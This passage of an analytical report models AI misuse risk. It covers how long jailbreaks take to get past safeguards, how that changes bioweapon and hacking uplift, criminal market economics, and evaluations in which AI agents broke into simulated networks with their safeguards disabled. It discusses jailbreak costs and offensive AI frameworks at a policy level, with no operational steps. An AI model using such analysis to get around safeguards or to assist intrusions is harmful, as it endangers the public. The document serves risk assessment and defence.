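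The four-week attackers run out of time before they get past the safeguard. The 12-week attackers have four weeks left and a 1% chance of success, the same as if they had ignored the AI model. The 40-week attackers have 32 weeks left and an 8% chance. The guarded model therefore adds 0.15 expected successes a year, all from the 40-week attackers, compared with 1.50 for the unguarded model. With the misprinted formula, R_none would be 1.90, and releasing the guarded model would seem to prevent 1.35 successful attacks a year.

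If someone then publishes a free jailbreak that takes no time to use, expected successes return to 1.90, an increase of 1.35. The least committed group accounts for 0.80 of that increase, the middle group for 0.45 and the most committed for 0.10. Each of the most committed attackers is far more dangerous, but there are only five of them, and the safeguard had hardly held them back.

A partial reduction in evasion time does much less damage. If the safeguard took four weeks to evade instead of eight, the least committed group would still run out of time. Assuming the chance of success changes linearly between the figures in the table, expected successes would rise from 0.55 to about 0.83. Cutting the remaining four weeks to zero would raise them to 1.90.

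The formula for p_post gives too low an estimate when safeguards are very strong. If evasion took 11 weeks, the 12-week attackers would have only one week of help, and the formula would put their chance of success below the 1% they have without any AI model. They would do better to give up on the AI model, so p_post should never fall below p_none.

To use a jailbreak's price in this model, we have to convert dollars into time. If a novice values his time at $25 an hour, FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 equals about 14 weeks of full-time work, enough to stop everyone in the example except the 40-week group. If 100 people share the cost, each person's share equals less than six hours of work, which would stop almost nobody. The conversion is rough, but only a very large error would cancel out the effect of sharing.

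### How long does a developer have to respond?

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards, in which novices start their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless on a chosen day. Risk passed the developer's limit three months later and eventually levelled off. Their hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying the problem, so it would have acted in time. However, the one-month promise is arbitrary, and the three-month delay depends on example values.

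The delay occurs because attempts take time. Someone who starts on the day the jailbreak appears may still have months of work to do, and someone who has already started keeps their progress. The same reasoning applies to the three groups if each attempt begins with the eight weeks of evasion and a success counts when the attempt ends. The expected number of successes per year then rises from 0.55 to 1.35 after four weeks, 1.80 after 12 weeks and 1.90 after 40 weeks.

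If the developer's limit were one success a year, risk would pass it within four weeks, before a response that takes a month was complete. The least committed attackers gain most from the jailbreak and also finish first, so a developer can't assume that it has three months to respond. But passing the limit briefly would do little harm, because the jailbreak would add only about 0.03 expected successes in the first four weeks, compared with about 0.5 over six months.

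The simulation makes three assumptions. The first is that a jailbroken model is as helpful as an unguarded one, which slightly overstates the risk because of the jailbreak tax that Zhu and colleagues measured. The second is that a person's rate of progress depends only on how far they have got and which model they can use. The third, and most doubtful, is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. News of a free jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

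### Would the same number of people try?

The uplift model also treats the number of attempts as fixed. This is one of six simplifying assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues admit are false. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, which here would mean estimating how many people would try if a jailbreak were free, instead of how many try now. If the free jailbreak in the example attracted another 80 people with four weeks to spare, expected successes would rise from 1.90 to 2.70.

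In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that someone who thinks a biological weapon would take a year to build, with a 1% chance of success, is less likely to try than someone who expects it to take three months with a 20% chance. He estimates the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. His model has six parameters: the number of people in each of three groups, the share who could make a virus, the share who could overcome the practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the virus spreads widely, and the number of deaths if it does.

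He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and also helps attackers plan. The number of people capable of an attack rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he thinks are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates, even though he doubles the share of those groups who would try. The 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02–1.4% before the change and 0.15–13% after. A panel of six experts and five forecasters gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

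Righetti's estimate for the share who would try rests on very little evidence. Public records list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, but attackers may share a jailbreak or imitate one another. This changes how successes are spread over time but, for given chances of success, not their average number. If attempts are independent, an average of 1.90 successes a year means an 85% chance of at least one in a given year, and an average of 0.55 means a 42% chance. If successes come in clusters, more years will pass without a successful attack, but the worst years will have more of them.

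Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would on an unguarded model. In practice they can skip a request the model refuses and look up the answer elsewhere. A developer would then overestimate how much its safeguards slow people down.

The value of p_none also changes as other tools improve. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. It uses criteria like those of the Frontier Model Forum and adds how easy the jailbreak is to find. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores zero. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have been rated severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak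 would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

In the same way, if someone released an equally capable open-weight model in the three-group example, R_none would rise to 1.90 and the guarded model's uplift would fall to zero. Calculating uplift one model at a time can be misleading. If two developers each offered an equally capable unguarded model, withdrawing either one would leave expected successes at 1.90. Each developer could truthfully report no uplift, although the two models together add 1.50 expected successes.

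### Biological and chemical weapons compared with hacking

The uplift model suits some kinds of misuse much better than others.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Requests needed | Usually many, over weeks or months | Sometimes very few |
| Physical steps | Obtaining materials and laboratory work | Often none |
| Profit | Rarely the aim | Often the aim |
| Time from jailbreak to harm | Probably weeks or months | Potentially hours or days |
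| Repeated attempts | Slow and risky | Often cheap |

Clymer and colleagues had in mind threats like those in the middle column. They say their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave open how to handle threats that develop too quickly for a developer to respond. Hacking can have both features. An AI agent can also carry out much of an attack itself, so the time an attacker will put in is a poor measure of what limits him. His computing budget may be a better measure. AISI's simulated network attacks cost less than $100 a run.

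The number of hacking attempts is also less likely to stay fixed, because hacking can be profitable. A criminal who makes money from one attack can use it to pay for the next, and others may copy him. A person who wants to cause an epidemic is much less likely to respond to a small change in price, though he may respond to a large change in the chance of success.

Many requests that help hackers are also part of ordinary security work. Anthropic tries to stop Claude Fable 5 from writing exploits but generally lets it look for flaws that other widely available tools can already find. The evasion time for those requests is often zero by design, so a realistic version of E(r) would have to count only the steps that the safeguards are meant to block.

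An attacker who gets every answer he wants about biological weapons still has to do the physical work of making them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that barriers to producing such weapons leave substantial uncertainty about how AI affects the real risk. METR (2026) describes a trial that measured something close to the gap between p_pre and p_none. The research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models with their safety filters switched off. The novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks like those involved in rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, so there was no sign that AI helped people to finish, although it seemed to help with some individual steps.

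By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it on biology tasks done on a computer. A developer who used that result to estimate p_pre could greatly overstate the risk from a jailbreak. But the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

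Forecasters also expect harm to rise less than laboratory skill does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. In the uplift model, multiplying everyone's chance of success by five would multiply the expected harm by five. The forecasters may think that other steps in an attack would still stop most attackers, or that the people in such trials are unlike real attackers.

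An earlier survey suggests that safeguards could prevent most of the added risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, the two measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase, but these figures don't show how much each would contribute.

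For hacking, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They estimated the annual damage from each as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Unlike Clymer and colleagues, they let AI change all four factors. AI models from late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. No single factor explained most of the increases, and AI did not consistently help less skilled attackers more than skilled ones. These estimates assume unrestricted access to AI, so they correspond to the unguarded model in the three-group example. A developer would still need an evasion curve to estimate how much of the increase its safeguards prevent.

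Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against using them for decisions. Most of the estimates came from an AI model simulating security experts. Nine human experts assessed only one of the scenarios, and they predicted much larger increases in damage than the AI model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success. A red team can measure evasion time fairly well, but multiplying it by such uncertain quantities still gives a very uncertain estimate of harm.

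### Weighing severity by likelihood

A developer can't build a full uplift model for every harmful request. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose a simpler score for a single answer:

expected harm = severity × chance that the user can carry it out, given the answer

Severity runs from 1 for minor harm to 5 for catastrophe. The chance of carrying out the harm falls as its execution cost rises. Execution cost is the part of attack cost that remains after a jailbreak has worked. It is also scored from 1 to 5, and covers the expertise, equipment and time the user would need, as well as legal obstacles. An AI model assigned the scores, and people checked a sample.

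Chen and colleagues found that AI models refuse harmful requests more reliably when the requests would be expensive and impractical to carry out. Among requests of medium severity, one of OpenAI's open-weight models complied with 34.4% of those that cost almost nothing to carry out and none of the most expensive. Standard tests of safeguards contain too many expensive requests. Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations had average cost scores of 1.35 and 1.13, while requests in four common test sets scored about one and a half times as high. A model can therefore do well on these tests and still comply with many of the harmful requests people actually make.

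This doesn't mean developers should relax their safeguards against expensive harms. A five-point scale counts a catastrophe as only five times as bad as a minor harm. Suppose one attack would kill a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, while another would kill one person and has a 1 in 2 chance. The first causes 100 expected deaths and the second causes 0.5, so the first deserves much stronger safeguards even though it is far less likely to succeed.

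The score also leaves out how many people would make the request and whether they need the AI model. People can often carry out cheap harms without help, in which case p_none is already close to p_pre and a refusal prevents little. But when AI makes a cheap harm much easier to repeat, as with phishing, the uplift can be large even though each attack does limited damage.

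## Have cheap tools brought in less skilled attackers?

The uplift model requires an estimate of how many people will attempt an attack, but it can't predict how that number changes when attacks get cheaper. Hacking is the best field to study for an answer. Criminals have been able to rent ready-made tools since about 2006, and British officials have reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026.

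Cheaper tools could lead to more attacks, more attackers or less skilled attackers, and these are separate claims. If 100 skilled groups each attempted 50 break-ins a month and 1,000 novices each attempted five, several different changes could each double the total.

| What changes | Attackers | Share who are novices | Attempts per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,100 | 91% | 10,000 |
| Everyone makes twice as many attempts | 1,100 | 91% | 20,000 |
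| Only the skilled groups do more, three times as much as before | 1,100 | 91% | 20,000 |
| Twice as many groups and twice as many novices | 2,200 | 91% | 20,000 |
| Another 2,000 novices join | 3,100 | 97% | 20,000 |

Someone who only counts attacks can't tell which of these changes has happened. The difference matters to defenders because a small extra cost per attempt mainly deters novices.

### What criminals could buy before AI

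Exploit kits supplied only one part of a criminal business. *Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) measured how many of the other parts were for sale. If criminals can buy all of them, a newcomer can replace technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy".

The researchers used data from eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, from Silk Road to AlphaBay. They excluded most of the drug listings, which left 44,060 listings. They labelled 1,500 of these by hand and trained a program to sort the rest. The program recognised about three quarters of the listings in an average category. They estimated sales from the feedback that buyers left, so the revenue figures are minimums.

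| Part of a criminal business | Listings | Median price | Revenue over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out (largely payment-card details) | 12,125 | $15 | $7,864,000 |
| Website services | 664 | $9 | $286,000 |
| Email lists and spam | 550 | $7 | $97,000 |
| Phone services | 261 | $10 | $75,000 |
| Malware | 310 | $5 | $58,000 |
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 125 | $15 | $47,000 |
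| Exploits | 115 | $5 | $18,000 |
| Remote-access tools | 105 | $5 | $16,000 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $6 | $13,000 |
| Hosting | 20 | $16 | $1,000 |

Cash-out made up 93% of the revenue. Many cash-out buyers bought card details, which let them commit fraud without hacking anyone. The tools for attacking computers and phones (malware, botnets, exploits, remote-access tools and apps) brought in only about $151,000 in six years, an amount Blackhole's author reportedly earned in three months.

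The median exploit listing cost about $5, so price was not what kept people out. But that bought something ordinary, such as a malicious macro for Microsoft Office, and buyers left only 1,335 pieces of feedback on exploits over the whole period. They spent far more, at least $2.6 million, on guides, including ones on scamming and making money. This suggests plenty of people wanted to get into crime, but few of them bought hacking tools on these markets.

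Van Wegberg and colleagues found no listings for three of the parts they looked for, including customer support for the victims of scams and extortion. According to an FBI figure they cite, ransomware gangs made over $1 billion in 2016. If newcomers could have assembled a ransomware business from bought parts, such profits should have attracted many of them, and sales of the parts should have soared. Monthly revenue from everything except cash-out tripled between 2013 and 2017, but only from about $5,000 to $15,000. The researchers conclude that barriers to entry remained. According to Computable, a Dutch-language technology news site, van Wegberg's doctoral thesis similarly concludes that aspiring criminals did not yet often buy standard tools on these markets.

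An economic theory about when firms buy a part and when they make it themselves helps explain the gaps. Strangers can easily trade a standard product, such as a list of email addresses, because one seller's version is much like another's. Malware for a particular target requires the buyer and seller to work together and trust each other, so they trade on invitation-only forums or within a gang. A novice can buy the standard parts but needs skill to fit them together. AI could lower this barrier, because an agent can adapt a standard tool to a particular target without a trusted specialist.

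The study covers only part of the criminal economy. Anonymous markets are poorly suited to subscriptions, so the study would have missed most exploit-kit rentals. *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum* (Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán, 2021) describes forums as another important channel. The study's sales figures are also low. Its data show $223 million in total trade on AlphaBay, while American prosecutors estimated about $450 million, which the study's researchers consider a slight overestimate. But even if revenue from attack tools were doubled, it would still be tiny compared with ransomware profits.

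Ready-made services did attract beginners to one kind of attack. A booter is a rented service that floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working, and the customer needs no technical skill. Van Wegberg and colleagues cite a study of victims which found that most of these attacks were by ordinary consumers on other consumers. Selling the service could be lucrative, and British police said one young operator had made $385,000. Booters are the clearest case before AI of a cheap tool bringing in less skilled attackers. They attracted beginners because the service carried out the whole attack and the customer didn't have to make money from it.

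### Why a cheap tool may not pay

Most other attackers do have to make money. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users seem to escape harm each year although so many have weak defences. Someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average. Security engineers often assume that an attacker will find a system's weakest point, which makes sense for one attacker with one target but not for attacks on that scale. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

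With invented numbers, suppose the name opens one account in 1,000 and each opened account yields $500. The attacker then gains an average of 50 cents per person tried. If finding each name takes five minutes of work at $10 an hour, it costs about 83 cents. An attacker who tried this on a million people would get into 1,000 accounts and still lose about $333,000.

Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals need either an attack whose costs scale well or an efficient way of finding the few victims worth attacking in a large population. A cheaper exploit therefore brings in newcomers only if the exploit's cost was what made the attack unprofitable. Even a free exploit won't help them if finding victims or collecting the money costs too much.

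The argument does not cover people who attack for revenge or a cause, as many of the booters' customers do. It also depends on the price of labour. An AI agent that found dogs' names for a cent each would turn the loss in the example into a large profit, for experienced criminals and newcomers alike.

### Why criminals keep using old exploits

Established attackers also leave most known flaws alone. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) cite earlier research that found web attacks used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. They argue that attackers keep using an old exploit for as long as it earns enough because a new one takes a lot of work to develop.

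On their assumptions, a new exploit pays for itself if

r × M / (λ + δ) > C

where r is the daily income from each computer, M is the number of computers the new exploit can reach that the old ones can't, λ is the rate at which owners fix the flaw, δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and C is the cost of developing the exploit.

Suppose λ + δ is 1% a day and r is one cent. Each extra computer is then worth $1 in total, so a $20,000 exploit has to reach 20,000 extra computers to break even, while a $1,000 exploit has to reach only 1,000. If the attacker already has a reliable exploit for the same version of the same program, a second one reaches almost no extra computers and isn't worth even $1,000.

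Allodi and colleagues tested the model on Symantec's records of up to three years of attacks on more than a million computers. They compared each attack with a later one on the same kind of system, for a total of 2.3 million observations. For roughly the first 800 days, the later attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a different one. When the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier study of a similar number of computers, found that an exploit lasted two years before a new one replaced it.

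Attackers rarely used two exploits for the same version of a program. The one clear exception, involving two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, fits the model because the second exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the first and took almost no work to make. Results for server software were less clear.

Other explanations besides work aversion are possible. The few people who can write good exploits may have no time to write more, or attackers may struggle to find suppliers. Allodi and colleagues think the competitive markets for exploits are evidence against a few overworked developers being the cause, but they can't rule it out. Their regression also explains only about 13% of the variation in how many computers were attacked.

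AI would be important in either case, even without new attackers. If cost holds attackers back, existing attackers will use more exploits as they get cheaper. In the extreme case where the cost, C, is zero, the model allows for an attacker who exploits any flaw, as traditional security advice assumes. If the obstacle is a shortage of skilled developers, AI could supply the missing skill.

Symantec's data don't show who was behind each attack, so we can't tell from them whether newcomers were joining. A newcomer would probably start with old exploits, which are cheap and still work on many computers, but an experienced criminal who saw no reason to change would use them too.

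### What changed in autumn 2026?

Officials warned in the summer of 2026 that AI could transform hacking within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers had since issued fixes at record rates, but that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. This was Martin's own summary, not an official finding.

Two months later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, with victims in several sectors. This is compatible with the earlier report, since the rise may have only just begun when that report appeared. News of attacks also takes time to emerge. For example, the European Commission noticed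 an attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November.

The NCSC attributes the rise largely to the wide availability of "agentic offensive frameworks", which let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Their developers originally meant them for authorised security tests, but attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models or with access from illicit resellers.

This combination lowers every cost in the attacker's condition. Anyone can download an open-source framework, so attackers don't have to develop their own. The agent replaces hours of labour, which reduces c. Open-weight models and resold access both reduce the risk of a ban, which reduces s. Attackers may not need to jailbreak a well-guarded model.

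According to the NCSC, the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that the agents ran ordinary security software that attackers already had. Yet the agency also says the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because an agent works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly, learns from its failures immediately and costs little to run. It might take minutes to find a forgotten password or key that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

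The first effect of cheap automation has been that attackers use familiar methods on more targets rather than develop new exploits, as we would expect from the research on work-averse attackers. Defenders therefore already know what to do. The NCSC says that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

The reports by Martin and Faisal give no number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. Some of it may come from criminals who used to run the same tools by hand and now use an agent, which increases the count of AI-assisted attacks but not the total. Better detection may also have contributed, since the frameworks are easy to spot and investigators probably look harder for a tool once it becomes notorious. However, the total number of attempts probably rose too, given the NCSC's account of faster and more exhaustive searches.

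The attack on the European Commission shows that cheap tools can disrupt a major institution. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than 10 days. Some of the disruption came from the Commission taking services offline as a precaution. Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified the tool as ARTEX, an open-source framework that the NCSC describes as attracting the most attention. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), the EU had not previously reported an attack using an AI tool.

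### How skilled are the attackers?

The Commission has not said who attacked it, and *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) describes the culprit as an unknown individual or group. The attacker's use of ARTEX doesn't narrow this down, because the FBI had warned a week before the Commission's announcement that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. A cheap tool is therefore not a sign of an unskilled attacker. Neither is noise, because the framework produces it even when the user is an expert.

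Most official statements emphasise scale, and the threats they describe do not require an influx of novices. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, links the growing risk of large-scale exploitation to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, because years of underinvestment in technology have left old weaknesses for AI to find.

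There are still good reasons to expect one. David Chismon, another senior NCSC official, argues in Martin's September report that attacks suit automation because an exploit either works or it doesn't, which makes success easy to measure. Chismon worried that this favours attackers over defenders, but it should also favour beginners. A novice often can't judge an AI model's answers, but anyone who runs a hacking agent can see whether it got in, and the agent can correct many of its own mistakes.

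An agent also automates more of an attack than an exploit kit did. A kit's renter had to find victims or pay for traffic, but an agent can search an organisation's public systems for weaknesses and then exploit them. For a novice who only wants to cause disruption, this is close to the complete service that made booters popular. Novices who want money may find it harder to get started, because they still have to know what to steal, whom to threaten and how to collect payment without being caught.

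Attacks that use AI have clearly increased, and attacks overall have probably increased too. An increase in the number of attackers is plausible, because lower costs should make some attacks worthwhile for people who previously stayed out. But a few hundred existing criminals with AI agents running around the clock could produce the same rise in attacks. The free malicious chatbots that Lin and colleagues found were popular, but this is weak evidence of actual attacks because nobody knows how many uses led to one.

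The third claim, that attackers are now less skilled, has the weakest support. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that more kinds of attacker would gain the means to break into systems. Cheap frameworks make that forecast plausible, but attackers who gain the means may not use them. AI also helps experts work faster, and Murray and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the less skilled.

What attackers do after a break-in would be better evidence of their skill. Faisal reports that some of the autumn attacks caused downtime, while others left a foothold inside a network for an agent or a person to use later. If many novices are joining, investigators should find a growing share of footholds that nobody uses competently, with no valuable data taken and no workable ransom demand. The Commission said it knew of no ransom demand and had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly.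 The attackers may not have known how to profit from their access, they may have been spies who never wanted a ransom, or the Commission may have stopped them in time. A single case can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing several hundred break-ins from before and after September might.

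## What becomes worth attacking, and what does that cost defenders?

Lower attack costs can change who the victims are, even if the attackers stay the same. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, made this argument about large language models (LLMs). They imagine a capable criminal group that already runs ransomware or large phishing campaigns and is short of money and staff time. For this group, an attack is worth

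value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The group pays the discovery cost once, however many people it attacks. It recovers that cost from many victims, whereas in the attacker's condition several criminals split it among themselves. So criminals have had to choose between putting a lot of work into one rich target, such as a bank, and attacking huge numbers of people in the same crude way. Carlini and colleagues argue that AI lets criminals do both at once.

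### Small software products

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, because someone still has to work out how the program functions. Suppose a criminal group makes an average of 20 cents per user of a vulnerable program, including users it never reaches. This figure and the others below are invented.

| | Popular program | Obscure program |
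|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Income from victims | $2,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of an exploit built by hand | $250,000 | $5,000 |
| Value of the attack | $1,750,000 | −$3,000 |
| Cost of an exploit built with AI | $250,000 | $100 |
| Value of the attack | $1,750,000 | $1,900 |

The number of users an obscure program needs to be worth attacking falls from 25,000 to 500. The $1,900 profit from attacking one obscure program is small, but a group that repeated the attack on 1,000 such programs would earn more than it could from the popular one.

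The table assumes that AI helps only with obscure programs, which was roughly true when Carlini and colleagues wrote. They had an AI agent look for flaws in 200 Chrome extensions. It reported flaws in 54, and people confirmed 19 of them, three of high severity and 16 of medium. About two thirds of the reports were wrong. An attacker can tolerate that error rate, because they can try an exploit and move on if it fails. But the agent found high-severity flaws in only 1.5% of the extensions.

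### Extortion tailored to the victim

Ransomware gangs usually threaten every victim with the loss of their files, because almost everyone wants their files back. Many victims probably have a secret they would pay more to protect, but a gang would have to read their messages to find it. Florêncio and Herley described this obstacle with the example of the dog's name, where finding the information costs more in labour than the information is worth.

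To test how far AI removes that obstacle, Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for passwords and measured precision, the share of reported passwords that were real.

| | Conventional tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | Just over 300 | Over 600 |
| Precision | Just under 70% | Over 95% |
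| Cost of searching all the emails | $1.50 | About $60–100 |

The conventional tool cost about half a cent per password and the language model 10 to 17 cents, but the language model found about 300 more passwords. It is the better choice if those additional passwords are worth more than they cost to find. Carlini and colleagues put the break-even value at $0.40 per password. The rounded figures in the table give a slightly lower threshold of 20 to 33 cents, since the additional passwords cost an extra $58.50 to $98.50 in total. For credit card numbers, the break-even value was $4.48.

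These thresholds are probably too low for modern email, because people now send fewer passwords that way. With a tenth as many passwords to find, the search would cost the same and the break-even value would rise to about $4. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that removing false results is free, which favours the less precise conventional tool.

The researchers then asked a model to describe each employee's relationships. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, although no single email stated it. It was the only model that could do this reliably, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. A blackmailer would have had to recover that whole sum from one man, so the attack was poor value in 2025.

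The cost of finding a useful secret varied widely with the material searched. A model found three incriminating conversations in 680 Enron phone calls and recordings for at most $15, or $5 each. Searching a million web images at about one cent per image turned up 12 with sensitive financial information, at a cost of more than $800 each.

AI also reduces the protection that some victims get from their language. When Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the conventional tool found 21 passwords, less than a tenth as many as in English. The language model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages.

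An attacker who finds a secret still has to persuade the victim to pay, then collect the money. The model also leaves out expected punishment. A gang that blackmails 1,000 people separately may give the police 1,000 complaints to investigate. Tailored extortion will probably spread first among ransomware gangs, which already have victims' files and ways to collect payment.

### How costs have changed since 2025

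Carlini and colleagues expected falling prices to make these attacks profitable eventually. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheap models in their password test, was already over 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 at launch, and better at the task. A similar fall would cut the cost of finding the affair from several thousand dollars to a few tens of dollars.

They also wrote that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, but that is no longer true. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Earlier in 2026, the best model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and it tested only one flaw, which it already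 knew was there. A real attacker would also pay for searches that find nothing, and would still have to build an exploit.

Broader tests show the same trend, but less dramatically. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months.

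### The price of a break-in

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, gives the best current figure for a complete intrusion. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's easier 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

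*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model was cheaper because it finished sooner, as both cost $10 or $11 an hour to run.

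Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test couldn't show whether a model would avoid detection. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, much as if they already had a foothold, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users to deceive.

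Other conditions may have made it harder, since the models had no internet access and a small network offers fewer ways in. AISI considers the result a lower bound on what the models can do.

Even so, $168 is low compared with what a break-in can earn. Fuentes and Ding found that criminals usually sold access to a company for more than $1,000. At that price, one success in six attempts would cover the computing cost. The seller would also have to pay for labour and for evading the model's safeguards, which may now cost much more than the computing. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

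Safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra will matter less once an open-weight model has the same capabilities. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, that will happen between about March and June 2027. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says the progress of frontier models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. Attackers may well spend $168 on computing to attack a company that was too small to justify days of an expert's time.

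### Why defence costs more than criminals earn

Criminals' earnings are a poor guide to what their crimes cost everyone else. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) counts victims' direct losses, the cost of defences, and indirect losses, such as the sales shops lose when people are afraid to pay online, as costs to society. The relative size of these costs varied by type of crime.

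| Type of crime | Rough scale per citizen per year | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and welfare fraud | A few hundred dollars | Defence and enforcement cost much less than the amount stolen |
| Payment-card fraud | A few tens of dollars | Defence costs about as much as the losses, and lost business several times more |
| New computer crimes | About two dollars in criminal earnings | Defence and indirect losses come to at least ten times the earnings |

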